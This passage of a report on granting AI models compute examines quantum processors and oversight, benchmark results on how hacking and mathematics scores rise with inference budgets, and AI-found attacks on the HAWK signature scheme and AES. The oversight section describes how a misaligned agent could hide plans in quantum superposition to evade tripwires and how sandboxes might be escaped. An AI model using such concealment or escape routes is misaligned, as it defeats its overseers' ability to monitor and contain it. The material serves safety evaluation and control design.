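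A claimed speedup can also disappear if someone finds a better classical algorithm. In 2016 Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any classical method then known. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that was not exponentially slower than the quantum one, provided it had comparable access to the data. Researchers then used similar methods to match several other quantum learning algorithms.

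In July 2026, IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* described a calculation on 70 logical qubits as beyond the reach of classical methods. Other researchers then simulated the circuit on ordinary hardware in about 159 hours of graphics-processor time. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) report this in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* and present a revised experiment. Because the simulation had exploited the qubits' arrangement in an open line, they joined the ends into a ring. They found no practical way to simulate the new 64-qubit circuit, but they expect classical methods to improve. A laboratory that bases its access rules on a published quantum advantage should expect to revise those rules.

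### More compute without new ideas

Sevilla and Moreno conclude that AI researchers can treat a quantum computer as a black box that speeds up some calculations. In their account, research usually begins with an exact statement of the problem, followed by solutions in theory, then slow programs and finally practical ones. Computer chess took this path from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper to Garry Kasparov's defeat in 1997. Quantum computing has helped at the later stages, but Sevilla and Moreno know of no case in which it led to a better statement of a problem. They believe alignment research is stuck at the first stage because there is no agreed formal statement of the whole problem. Quantum computing may therefore produce the equivalent of a compute overhang, but they do not expect it to bring new theoretical insight.

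They say the same about research on AI capabilities, but they have one worry. A speedup could make it practical to run some algorithms that are now too slow, and developers might then rely on raw search instead of designs they understand. The resulting systems would be harder to inspect and possibly less safe.

If the quantum processor is a black box to the model, a laboratory can test some of the processor's effects without owning one. For example, testers could multiply pairs of large primes, give the products to the model inside the sandbox, and offer it an imitation factoring service that looks up the answers. They would see what the model does when it can break encryption, years before any machine can. The method works for factoring because the testers already know the factors, but it works less well for chemistry, where they could supply only results that someone has already measured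 or calculated.

Sevilla and Moreno also give a reason not to rely on compute limits for long. They distinguish designing an agent to have good incentives from overseeing an agent that may not have them, and they argue that the design work should not depend on the hardware. They would not call a design safe if its safety depended on the agent being unable to acquire exponentially more computing power. Under their argument, a laboratory can still limit a model's compute during testing, but it cannot treat that limit as evidence that the model's goals are sound.

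### What an overseer can see

A monitoring program can copy an ordinary computer's memory and let it continue running, but it cannot do this with a quantum computer. The laws of physics forbid copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state yields ordinary bits and destroys the rest of the information. An overseer could run the same program many times and reconstruct the state from statistics, but the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to the number of weights that describe the state. For 50 qubits, that is about 10¹⁵ runs, which would take about 36,000 years at a thousand runs per second.

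Tripwires that depend on reading an agent's internal state may fail when part of the work happens on a quantum processor, because the overseer sees only the inputs and outputs. Sevilla and Moreno acknowledge that a misaligned agent has easier ways to hide its plans, such as encrypting them on an ordinary computer. But needless encryption looks suspicious, and overseers might shut the agent down for it. Keeping information in superposition has an innocent explanation, since the agent may just want the speedup. Sevilla and Moreno sketch a possible countermeasure, a tripwire inside the quantum program. An extra qubit would act as a flag, any branch of the calculation that set the flag would freeze, and the overseer would estimate the flag's weight without reading everything else. They leave the design of such tripwires as an open question.

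The laboratory's position is easier than this because its model runs on ordinary chips and sends the quantum processor a program written as text, so reviewers can read every program and keep every measured result. They can also replay small jobs on classical hardware. Storing the state of 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good workstation, but 50 qubits take about 18 million gigabytes. If the laboratory can replay a job in full on classical hardware, though, the model could have run it there too. Complete replay stops being possible at about the size where the quantum processor starts to be useful. Beyond that size, reviewers need problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring, where they only have to multiply the factors.

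A quantum computer has to be shielded from its surroundings, but Sevilla and Moreno argue that this would not confine an AI system running on it. A process inside the machine can affect the outside world if it gives up part of its superposition, and every quantum computer does so when it delivers a result. They also doubt that overseers could detect a breakout by checking whether part of the state had become classical, because that part may have been classical all along and the check itself would destroy a superposition. A sandbox around a quantum processor therefore needs the same network and account controls as any other.

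### Quantum access after verification

Sevilla and Moreno suggest delaying quantum access as part of iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme in which one AI system helps to build and check a stronger successor. They propose giving the checker a quantum computer and withholding it from the successor during the checks. The checker could then verify in reasonable time some things that would take the successor exponentially long to work out. They also suggest that the overseer could use a quantum computer to generate rewards from a probability distribution that a classical agent cannot compute, which would make the rewards harder to manipulate. The main purpose is to give the overseer an advantage, rather than to protect the world from a model with a quantum computer.

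Sevilla and Moreno doubt that anyone could enforce the delay, which is a practical concern now that companies rent out quantum computers through the cloud. Lupa.cz's Czech news round-up *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* reports that qBraid already provides access to hardware from 18 suppliers. But there are few quantum computers, their operators know who their customers are, and a model cannot copy a quantum processor to another server as it might copy its own weights. A laboratory and a handful of suppliers could probably restrict access to quantum computers more easily than access to ordinary compute.

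Sevilla and Moreno do not expect quantum computing to be relevant to current technical alignment research. They expect quantum techniques to become useful for safety only once researchers want to make their algorithms as efficient as possible. They do not call for a ban on quantum access for AI systems, and they leave open whether quantum machines will lead to more opaque AI and how easily outsiders could monitor the laboratories that own these machines.

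### Larger expectations

Spiropulu, a particle physicist, and Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, expect much more. They predict that AI and quantum computing will have merged by AI's centenary, which they place around 2050. They know of at least seventy algorithms with a quantum advantage and say many are useful for AI.

Their best argument is that a quantum computer could give an AI model better data to learn from. A chemistry model trained on approximate classical calculations cannot be more accurate than those calculations. A quantum computer could calculate more accurately, and could also simulate conditions that are almost impossible to measure, such as the fuel of a fusion reactor just before it ignites. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which a quantum computer worked directly on quantum states and learned their properties from exponentially fewer examples than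 classical methods need. A better classical algorithm cannot close this gap, unlike the one Tang closed for recommendations, because measuring each state separately loses the information. The advantage applies only to data that arrive in quantum form, and the equipment for passing such data from sensors to processors is still in development.

Sevilla and Moreno's black box does not account for the possibility that a quantum computer that adds no new ideas may still produce new training data. A model that has learned from this data keeps what it learned after the laboratory withdraws access, so the laboratory should review the use of a quantum processor to train a model separately from its use as a tool. Spiropulu and Neven are more cautious about the quantum versions of ordinary learning methods. They write "We don't know yet" about whether the theoretical advantages of these methods matter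 in practice.

*Quantum Event Horizon*, an essay by the legal scholar Mauritz Kop on the European Commission's Futurium website, gives a far shorter timetable. Kop expects AI agents to become "quantum-AI agents" within three to five years, able to break classical encryption and run quantum simulations. He calls the difficulty of governing them the quantum-AI control problem. Like Sevilla and Moreno, he argues that quantum states make an agent harder to monitor, but he draws much stronger conclusions. He proposes an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, impact assessments, regulatory sandboxes, and a "quantum-resistant constitution", a set of principles in which an agent could not find loopholes even with quantum computing. People would review the agent at strategic checkpoints and approve its major decisions.

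Kop also suggests "control via decoherence", a switch that would force a rogue agent's quantum processor into an ordinary classical state. This would be easy, since the difficult part is keeping the processor out of that state. But in the laboratory's case the switch would stop only the quantum processor, and the model would keep running on ordinary chips. Kop offers no evidence for his figure of three to five years, and he does not show that an agent needs quantum hardware to become dangerous. However, his checkpoints resemble staged access and would be just as useful for a model with a large classical cluster.

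### The hardware in late 2026

The best test of Kop's timetable is the size of the largest calculation today's machines can finish. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random circuits of increasing size on four leading processors and recorded the largest each could run before errors made the result unusable. They also converted the requirements of the best published methods for factoring a 2,048-bit number and for calculating an energy level of FeMoco into the same units, assuming a five-day run for each. Several of the team work for Quantinuum, whose machines ran the largest circuits.

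| Machine or task | Largest circuit (standard operations) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Google Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios-1 with error-corrected qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| *Needed for FeMoco* | 340 million | 800 |
| *Needed for a 2,048-bit number* | 250 million | 5,700 |

The machines are nearly fast enough, and some already are, but the circuits they can run are about 100,000 times too small. Repeating a calculation many times and correcting the statistics for noise raised Helios-1's score to about 20,000 operations but slowed it to one operation every three to four seconds. Proctor and colleagues estimate that if scores kept growing as they have since 2018, machines could not solve useful problems until between 2050 and 2070, and they expect the growth to level off sooner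 because physical qubits make too many errors. Error correction is the way around this limit, but their simple first version made Helios-1 much worse because the additional operations introduced more errors than the code removed.

A month later, Quantinuum reported much better error correction on the same machine. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored one logical qubit in 73 physical ones and found about 5 errors per million rounds of checking. That figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 trials of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 772 per million for Google's Willow in comparable tests. Each increase in code size reduced Quantinuum's errors about twelvefold, which is the most encouraging result for the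 long term.

Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it, though. When Lavasani and colleagues ran operations on pairs of logical qubits, they had to use a smaller code because Helios has only 98 physical qubits, and they found about 70 errors per million operations. They tested only Clifford operations, a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Useful algorithms also need other operations, which usually take far more resources to protect. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a more compact code on Helios that encodes two logical qubits in 20 physical data qubits. Its error rate was about 4.5 times lower than that of a version with ten data qubits.

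The term "logical qubits" can mean very different things from one announcement to the next. Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms with a code that detects errors but cannot correct them. Martiel and colleagues also detected errors and discarded the affected runs, keeping about 4 in 10,000. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 error-corrected logical qubits, but did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant. A laboratory that based an AI system's access on the number of logical qubits would therefore treat machines with very different capabilities as equal. Proctor and colleagues' measure, the size of circuit a machine can complete, would be a better basis for that decision.

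Companies and governments plan rapid progress. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* reports that Quantinuum expects to have Apollo, a fully fault-tolerant machine, by 2029. The company projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would give 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. Lavasani and colleagues' results make this plausible if the error rate keeps falling twelvefold with each increase in code size. Six more such reductions would bring it from 5 per million down to about 2 per trillion. That would take 271 data qubits per logical qubit, or about 27,000 for 100 logical qubits. But the trend rests on only two steps so far, and the experiment needed nearly as many helper qubits as data qubits.

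The United States Department of Energy has set a nearer target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 difficult operations by the end of 2028, through a competition worth up to $215 million, according to OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. The figures so far are 70 logical qubits and 438 difficult operations. Even the target is well short of what simulating FeMoco would require, which is about 1,459 logical qubits and a billion resource-intensive operations. Estimates of the hardware required vary widely. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that one simulation would need 100 million physical qubits at an error rate of one in a thousand, and far fewer if the rate were ten times lower. In Live Science, Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who also worked on the benchmark, expects a scaled-up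 Helios to do useful work with fewer than a million.

### What a model could do with a rented processor

With a cloud account in late 2026, the laboratory's model could run circuits of a few hundred to a few thousand operations and receive strings of bits. It could repeat published physics experiments, try out small optimisation problems and study the machine's errors. It could not break the encryption that protects the laboratory's network, calculate the properties of FeMoco or search for passwords faster than an ordinary processor. Some circuits would give it samples that no known classical method can produce. Martiel and colleagues obtained 1,389 such samples in 14.5 minutes of machine time, but the samples have no known use beyond demonstrating that the processor works. The model would not need a quantum computer to design quantum programs, which language models already do with classical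 simulators.

For now, giving a model an account on a cloud quantum computer is riskier than the quantum computation it provides. The processor sits outside the sandbox, accepts programs and returns data, so a model allowed to contact it directly has a channel to the internet and perhaps money to spend. The laboratory can remove most of this risk by having a separate service forward the model's circuits and return only the measured bits.

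The permission also needs to expire when the hardware changes. If the laboratory allows its model to use "the supplier's quantum processor" in 2026 and the supplier installs a fault-tolerant machine in 2029, the model gains new abilities without anyone at the laboratory approving them. A permission that names the machine and the largest circuit the model may run would lapse when the hardware changes, and the laboratory would have to review it again.

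## Experiments on how performance grows with the compute budget

Theorists can prove limits on a quantum speedup, but nobody has a comparable proof of how much a language model gains from extra conventional computing. Researchers therefore have to run the model at several budgets and compare its scores. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, scores in hacking and mathematics kept rising well beyond the budgets that testers usually allow, which is consistent with the overhang argument. Extra compute barely raised scores on some other kinds of task.

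### Ways to spend the budget

A model can use a larger compute budget to think for longer. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is an extreme example. Its neural network can choose a move at once, or it can first guide a search through thousands of possible continuations. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives its rating as 3,055 without the search, which is professional level, and 5,185 with it. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points lower should win about one game in 200,000. The weights are the same in both cases, so a tester who had switched off the search would have badly underestimated the program.

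A language model can use more compute to write out a longer chain of reasoning. The compute can instead go toward many attempts at the same task, made one after another or by parallel agents, with a checker that picks out a success. Agents can also divide a task among themselves, but researchers have mostly measured separate attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which can be large even when p is tiny. When p is 0.001, for example, the chance is about 63% with 1,000 attempts and 95% with 3,000. At $10 per attempt, a success costs $10,000 on average, which a laboratory or a well-funded attacker could easily pay.

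The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt on 1% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts at every task would solve only 1% of them. Real results usually fall between these cases. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The expected total would have been about 11 if every problem had had the same one-in-eight chance of being solved in each run, and six if the model could only ever solve the same six problems.

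Someone also has to recognise which answers are right. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Accepted wrong answers then outnumber right ones by about ten to one, so the first accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time, however many attempts are allowed.

In a review of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, cites results from tasks with and without a good way to check answers. AlphaCode, a system for writing programs, solved almost none of its test problems on the first try, but more than 15% with 1,000 retries and more than 30% with a million. Programs are easy to check by running them. Where no automatic checker existed, Brown and colleagues found that majority votes and scoring by a second model stopped improving after several hundred attempts.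 Some dangerous tasks are also easy to check. A hacker knows immediately whether a password works, while a chemist may need months to find out whether a new compound does.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs at every task. In five of them it learned whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other five it learned only that the system had saved the answer. It could keep submitting answers until the budget ran out or it began to repeat itself. When its record of past work grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. These are the averages across the six models:

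| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | One long run | Best of ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
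| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The raw gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by very different factors. On TerminalBench the largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one, so a gain of 1.3 points is consistent with performance rising steeply with budget, and all six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. On HealthBench the budget grew more than 600-fold and the gain was 0.3 points. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, each worth about 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models.

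In the last two columns, the total budget is the same, and a task counts as solved if any of the ten shorter runs solves it. For HealthBench, success means an answer that scores above the median. A user would get the large improvement there only if they could tell which of ten pieces of medical advice is best. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 when it was not told.

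The newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, but they gained less from splitting the budget into separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long one. A laboratory that tested its newest model only with many short attempts could therefore underestimate it, even with a large total budget. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit because they used one simple agent design, and a better design might achieve more with the same number of tokens.

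### Cyber ranges and time horizons

Hacking results matter most for the laboratory's decision, because a model that can break into a network may also be able to break out of a sandbox. AISI tests models on short tasks, in which the agent must exploit a security flaw to find a hidden string, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it must carry out a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens and did not level off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent.

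AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

The short tasks follow a similar pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense of testing comes mainly from repeating many tasks several times.

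Researchers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that the agent completes with a given reliability. METR usually sets the reliability at 50%, and AISI uses 80% for its hacking tasks. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. It also found that the minimum number of tokens needed for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, or somewhat more slowly. If tokens were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times as large should therefore have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold. The horizon grew only about sevenfold, which suggests that models also fail on longer tasks for reasons that a larger budget does not fix.

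AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons, because without that limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A low limit is reasonable for comparing models, but a laboratory that took "2 hours" from such a comparison as its model's real horizon would be wrong by a factor of seven at a budget of about $10 per task.

METR's best-known study of time horizons, by Kwa, West and colleagues, avoided this problem by giving models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

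Researchers also disagree about how much of the rise in horizons comes from spending. Ord asks whether part of it reflects increasingly lavish use of compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that costs can rise because models now finish longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research capped spending on each task at between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost and found that horizons grew just as fast.

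AISI, by contrast, estimates that the recent trend in hacking is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million. This is compatible with Redwood's finding because Redwood's limit gives a 40-hour task 40 times the budget of a one-hour task, while AISI's gives both the same number of tokens. A laboratory that wants to know what its model can do on long tasks should increase the test budget with the length of the task.

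### Sixty-eight open problems

In August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős*, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Bloom, a mathematician, chose the conjectures from his collection of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models resolved none.

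Epoch AI, which ran the test, then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures, two and a half times as many as in the benchmark run, at a total cost of more than $220,000, about 11 times the benchmark run's roughly $20,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the extra attempts as a benchmark score. The budget per attempt was larger, the agent's set-up varied, and some problems received more attempts than others, so nobody can separate the effect of a longer attempt from that of an extra attempt or a different set-up.

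The benchmark run was also slightly flawed. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the "$300" limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score because it exceeded $300. The model could also see its remaining budget, which still showed about $140 when it had actually spent $300, and it might have worked differently with the correct figure. The $20,000 is about what 68 attempts at $300 would cost. At the real prices, the run as it took place would have cost closer to $37,000.

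The results for individual problems are more informative than the totals:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Number 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Number 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Number 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Number 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Number 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two needed no large budget. The others needed more than $300, and GPT-6 Astra still failed on them at least half the time. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and resolved none, but it made only a few attempts at most of them. If a model has a one-in-three chance of resolving a conjecture on each attempt, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time, so GPT-6 Astra may be able to resolve some of the 56 at the same budgets.

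Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Those proofs came from outside the test, so they do not extend its curve. But a forecast of what AI could soon do with these problems, based on the two solutions at $300, would have proved too low within two months.

### Where more compute stopped helping

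The performance of all six models on HealthBench levelled off before they reached the usual 16,000 tokens. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of the runs on HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath ended with tokens left because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. On HealthBench, the models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. More compute can therefore lower the quality of the final answer unless a checker keeps the best one.

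On the 32-step cyber range, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models stopped improving within 100 million tokens, apparently for different reasons. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest of the five, had already completed most of the steps, so its plateau offers safety testers no reassurance. The plateau of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, offers some, because the model seemed to lack the necessary ability.

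Long attempts also become less cost-effective. AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts at difficult tasks by the number of successes. As the budget grew, this cost per success fell at first because agents had time to finish. It then rose because the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts in which the agent had already made a fatal mistake or was pursuing a hopeless idea.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that agents either can do a task more cheaply than a person or cannot do it at all. On this view, returns to spending are high at first and then "you quickly hit a wall". A METR (2026) study of optimisation tasks likewise describes agents as better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones.

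This may be consistent with AISI's rising curves, because AISI's budgets are small. A $10 run costs far less than 14 hours of a security expert's time. Scores could rise with tokens over the whole range that AISI tested and still reach Cunningham's wall before a run cost as much as the expert. If so, the laboratory's tests at a few dollars per task cover the steepest part of the curve, and much of the planned ten-thousandfold increase would improve performance on short tasks only a little. It could still help a great deal with projects that would take people months.

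A plateau also depends on the method. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a single attempt typically levels off over time, but that a larger number of shorter, independent attempts could provide gains that extending the single attempt no longer does. Ord points out that many techniques reach a performance ceiling that extra compute cannot raise, but that companies keep developing techniques with higher ceilings. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A plateau measured this year is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform with next year's software.

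### Predicting a large budget from small ones

A laboratory could avoid testing its model at the largest budgets by measuring it at several small ones and extending the curve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a tester has measured these two rates with 100 separate attempts at each budget. If the success rate keeps rising by the same amount, about 18 percentage points, with each tenfold increase in tokens, it should reach 48% at 500 million. Allowing for chance in the two measurements, the 95% range is about 32% to 64%. At 20 billion tokens, ten thousand times the smaller budget, the prediction is 77%, with a range of about 50% to 100%.

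This range covers only chance errors in the measurements. The assumption of a steady rise may be a bigger source of error, since the curve could level off or suddenly become steeper. On the 32-step range, a tester who counted only complete attacks would have seen zero at every budget below 30 million tokens and might have predicted zero at 100 million. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning because it shows whether an agent gets closer to finishing as the budget grows. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones but still lists how to do this as an open question.

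Testers can measure performance at several points in one long run, or they can make a separate run at each budget. METR explains that the two methods give the same results only if the agent's choices do not depend on how much budget it expects to have. A person with a week to finish a job plans it differently from a person with a day. METR recommends telling agents their budget and says it is unclear how large the effect is in practice.

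Researchers can't safely use an older model's curve to predict how a newer model's performance will grow with compute. Newer models usually gain more from large budgets, although AISI also finds that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

### Testing at the budget to be granted

A small budget makes a test safer, but a model's failure to complete the 32-step attack with 10 million tokens does not justify giving it 100 million. Testers could instead run the model in a contained environment, at or above the budget it will receive. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of specific abilities that assume large inference budgets. He warns that rules based on training compute may miss what a model can do with a lot of inference compute. He estimates that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000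 times more inference compute. An attacker would need that much only for the few tasks that mattered.

Tests should cover the combined budget of everyone who will use the model, because 1,000 researchers who each make one attempt make 1,000 attempts in total. For a single task that the model solves once in a thousand tries, 3,000 test runs at $10 each would cost $30,000. Testing somewhat above the granted budget leaves a margin for falling prices and better agent software.

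High-budget tests in a closed environment are practical at present scales. GPT-6 Astra worked on the Erdős problems in a container with no network access, using an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and its proofs were checked in a separate container. Running each of AISI's 71 short hacking tasks five times, with 50 million tokens per run, would cost about $3,550. With ten thousand times as many tokens per run, the same tests would cost about $35 million. Few laboratories would pay this for one round of testing, so most would have to rely partly on extrapolating from smaller tests.

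The main objection to testing at the full compute budget is that it gives the system that computing power before testing is complete. Hacking is the hardest skill to test safely because a model would also use it to escape. Tests of mathematics or medical advice are less risky, but any agent that can run programs could try to escape during them.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by testing hacking ability first and raising the budget in steps. At 10 million tokens, it can count how many of the 32 steps the model completes on the simulated network, and allow 100 million only if it expects its sandbox to withstand a considerably more capable attacker. One tenfold increase can produce gains of up to 59%, so smaller steps make sense when the model is already close to completing the attack. The first run at each new level is still risky, even with smaller steps, and someone who considers any chance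 of escape unacceptable could reasonably conclude that the laboratory should never run the larger test.

The need for large inference budgets also limits how widely a dangerous ability can spread at first. Ord points out that if each copy of a model needs 100 times as much compute to reach a given level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so a cluster that could have run 12,500 copies would run 125. He adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study them before they are widely used.

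However, developers may be able to reduce the compute that an ability requires. DeepMind repeatedly trained AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves it had found using search, so that it played better without searching. Ord thinks the same method could plausibly work for language models, though he had seen no successful example by October 2025. If it works, a cap on inference compute will restrict the next model less than it restricted the one that produced the training data. The laboratory would have to test the new model from the smallest compute budget upwards.

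## Case reports from cryptanalysis and science

In the previous section's experiments, testers chose the problems beforehand and counted failures as well as successes. AI companies have also published individual successes from open research, often achieved with much larger budgets. The best documented are in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption. The same cases can support either giving AI systems more compute or withholding it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview and presents them as "cryptography research working as intended". An automatically written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), lists the same attacks as an incident or hazard, though the entry does not represent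 the OECD's official view.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

A digital signature lets anyone check who sent a message. The sender signs with a private key, and others verify the signature with the matching public key. HAWK was a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards institute, NIST, was considering it as a standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that nine candidates reached the third round in May 2026 and that HAWK was the only one built on lattices. By then, experts had reviewed HAWK for two years.

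A lattice is a regular grid of points, in cryptography usually with hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's public key describes a lattice in disguise, and an attacker who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Some lattices have symmetries that help with this, such as the quarter turn that leaves a square grid looking the same. Mythos Preview found a less obvious symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier research had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could use it in an attack, but had not settled whether finding one was feasible.

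Anthropic had several copies of the model work together in a sandbox, with mathematics software and published papers. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

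The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength, measured in bits. For HAWK-256, a small version its designers published as a target, the expected work falls from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Mythos Preview recovered keys that can forge signatures for two HAWK-256 public keys in a few hours on one server. If the new attack takes three hours, the older one would have taken about 23,000 years on the same server, assuming each operation takes equally long.

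HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the versions meant for real use, are still impractical to attack. Restoring their intended security would require keys twice as large, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor's newsletter, reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public. The team had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic shared it with them.

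Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both attacks the next day on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considers the HAWK result very meaningful, although it contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, a kind of work he thinks AI systems excel at. Another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, attacked HAWK with a different mathematical approach, so someone else would probably have exposed the weakness even if Anthropic had withheld its own model.

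### A week on AES

AES is one of the world's most widely used ciphers. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Nobody has a practical attack on all ten, so researchers study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven rounds, which dated from 2013.

Attacks of this type store intermediate results in a very large table and then look for matches. At one stage, the earlier method had to try 256 values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other ways to save time. Anthropic estimates that the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before, depending on how one measures running time.

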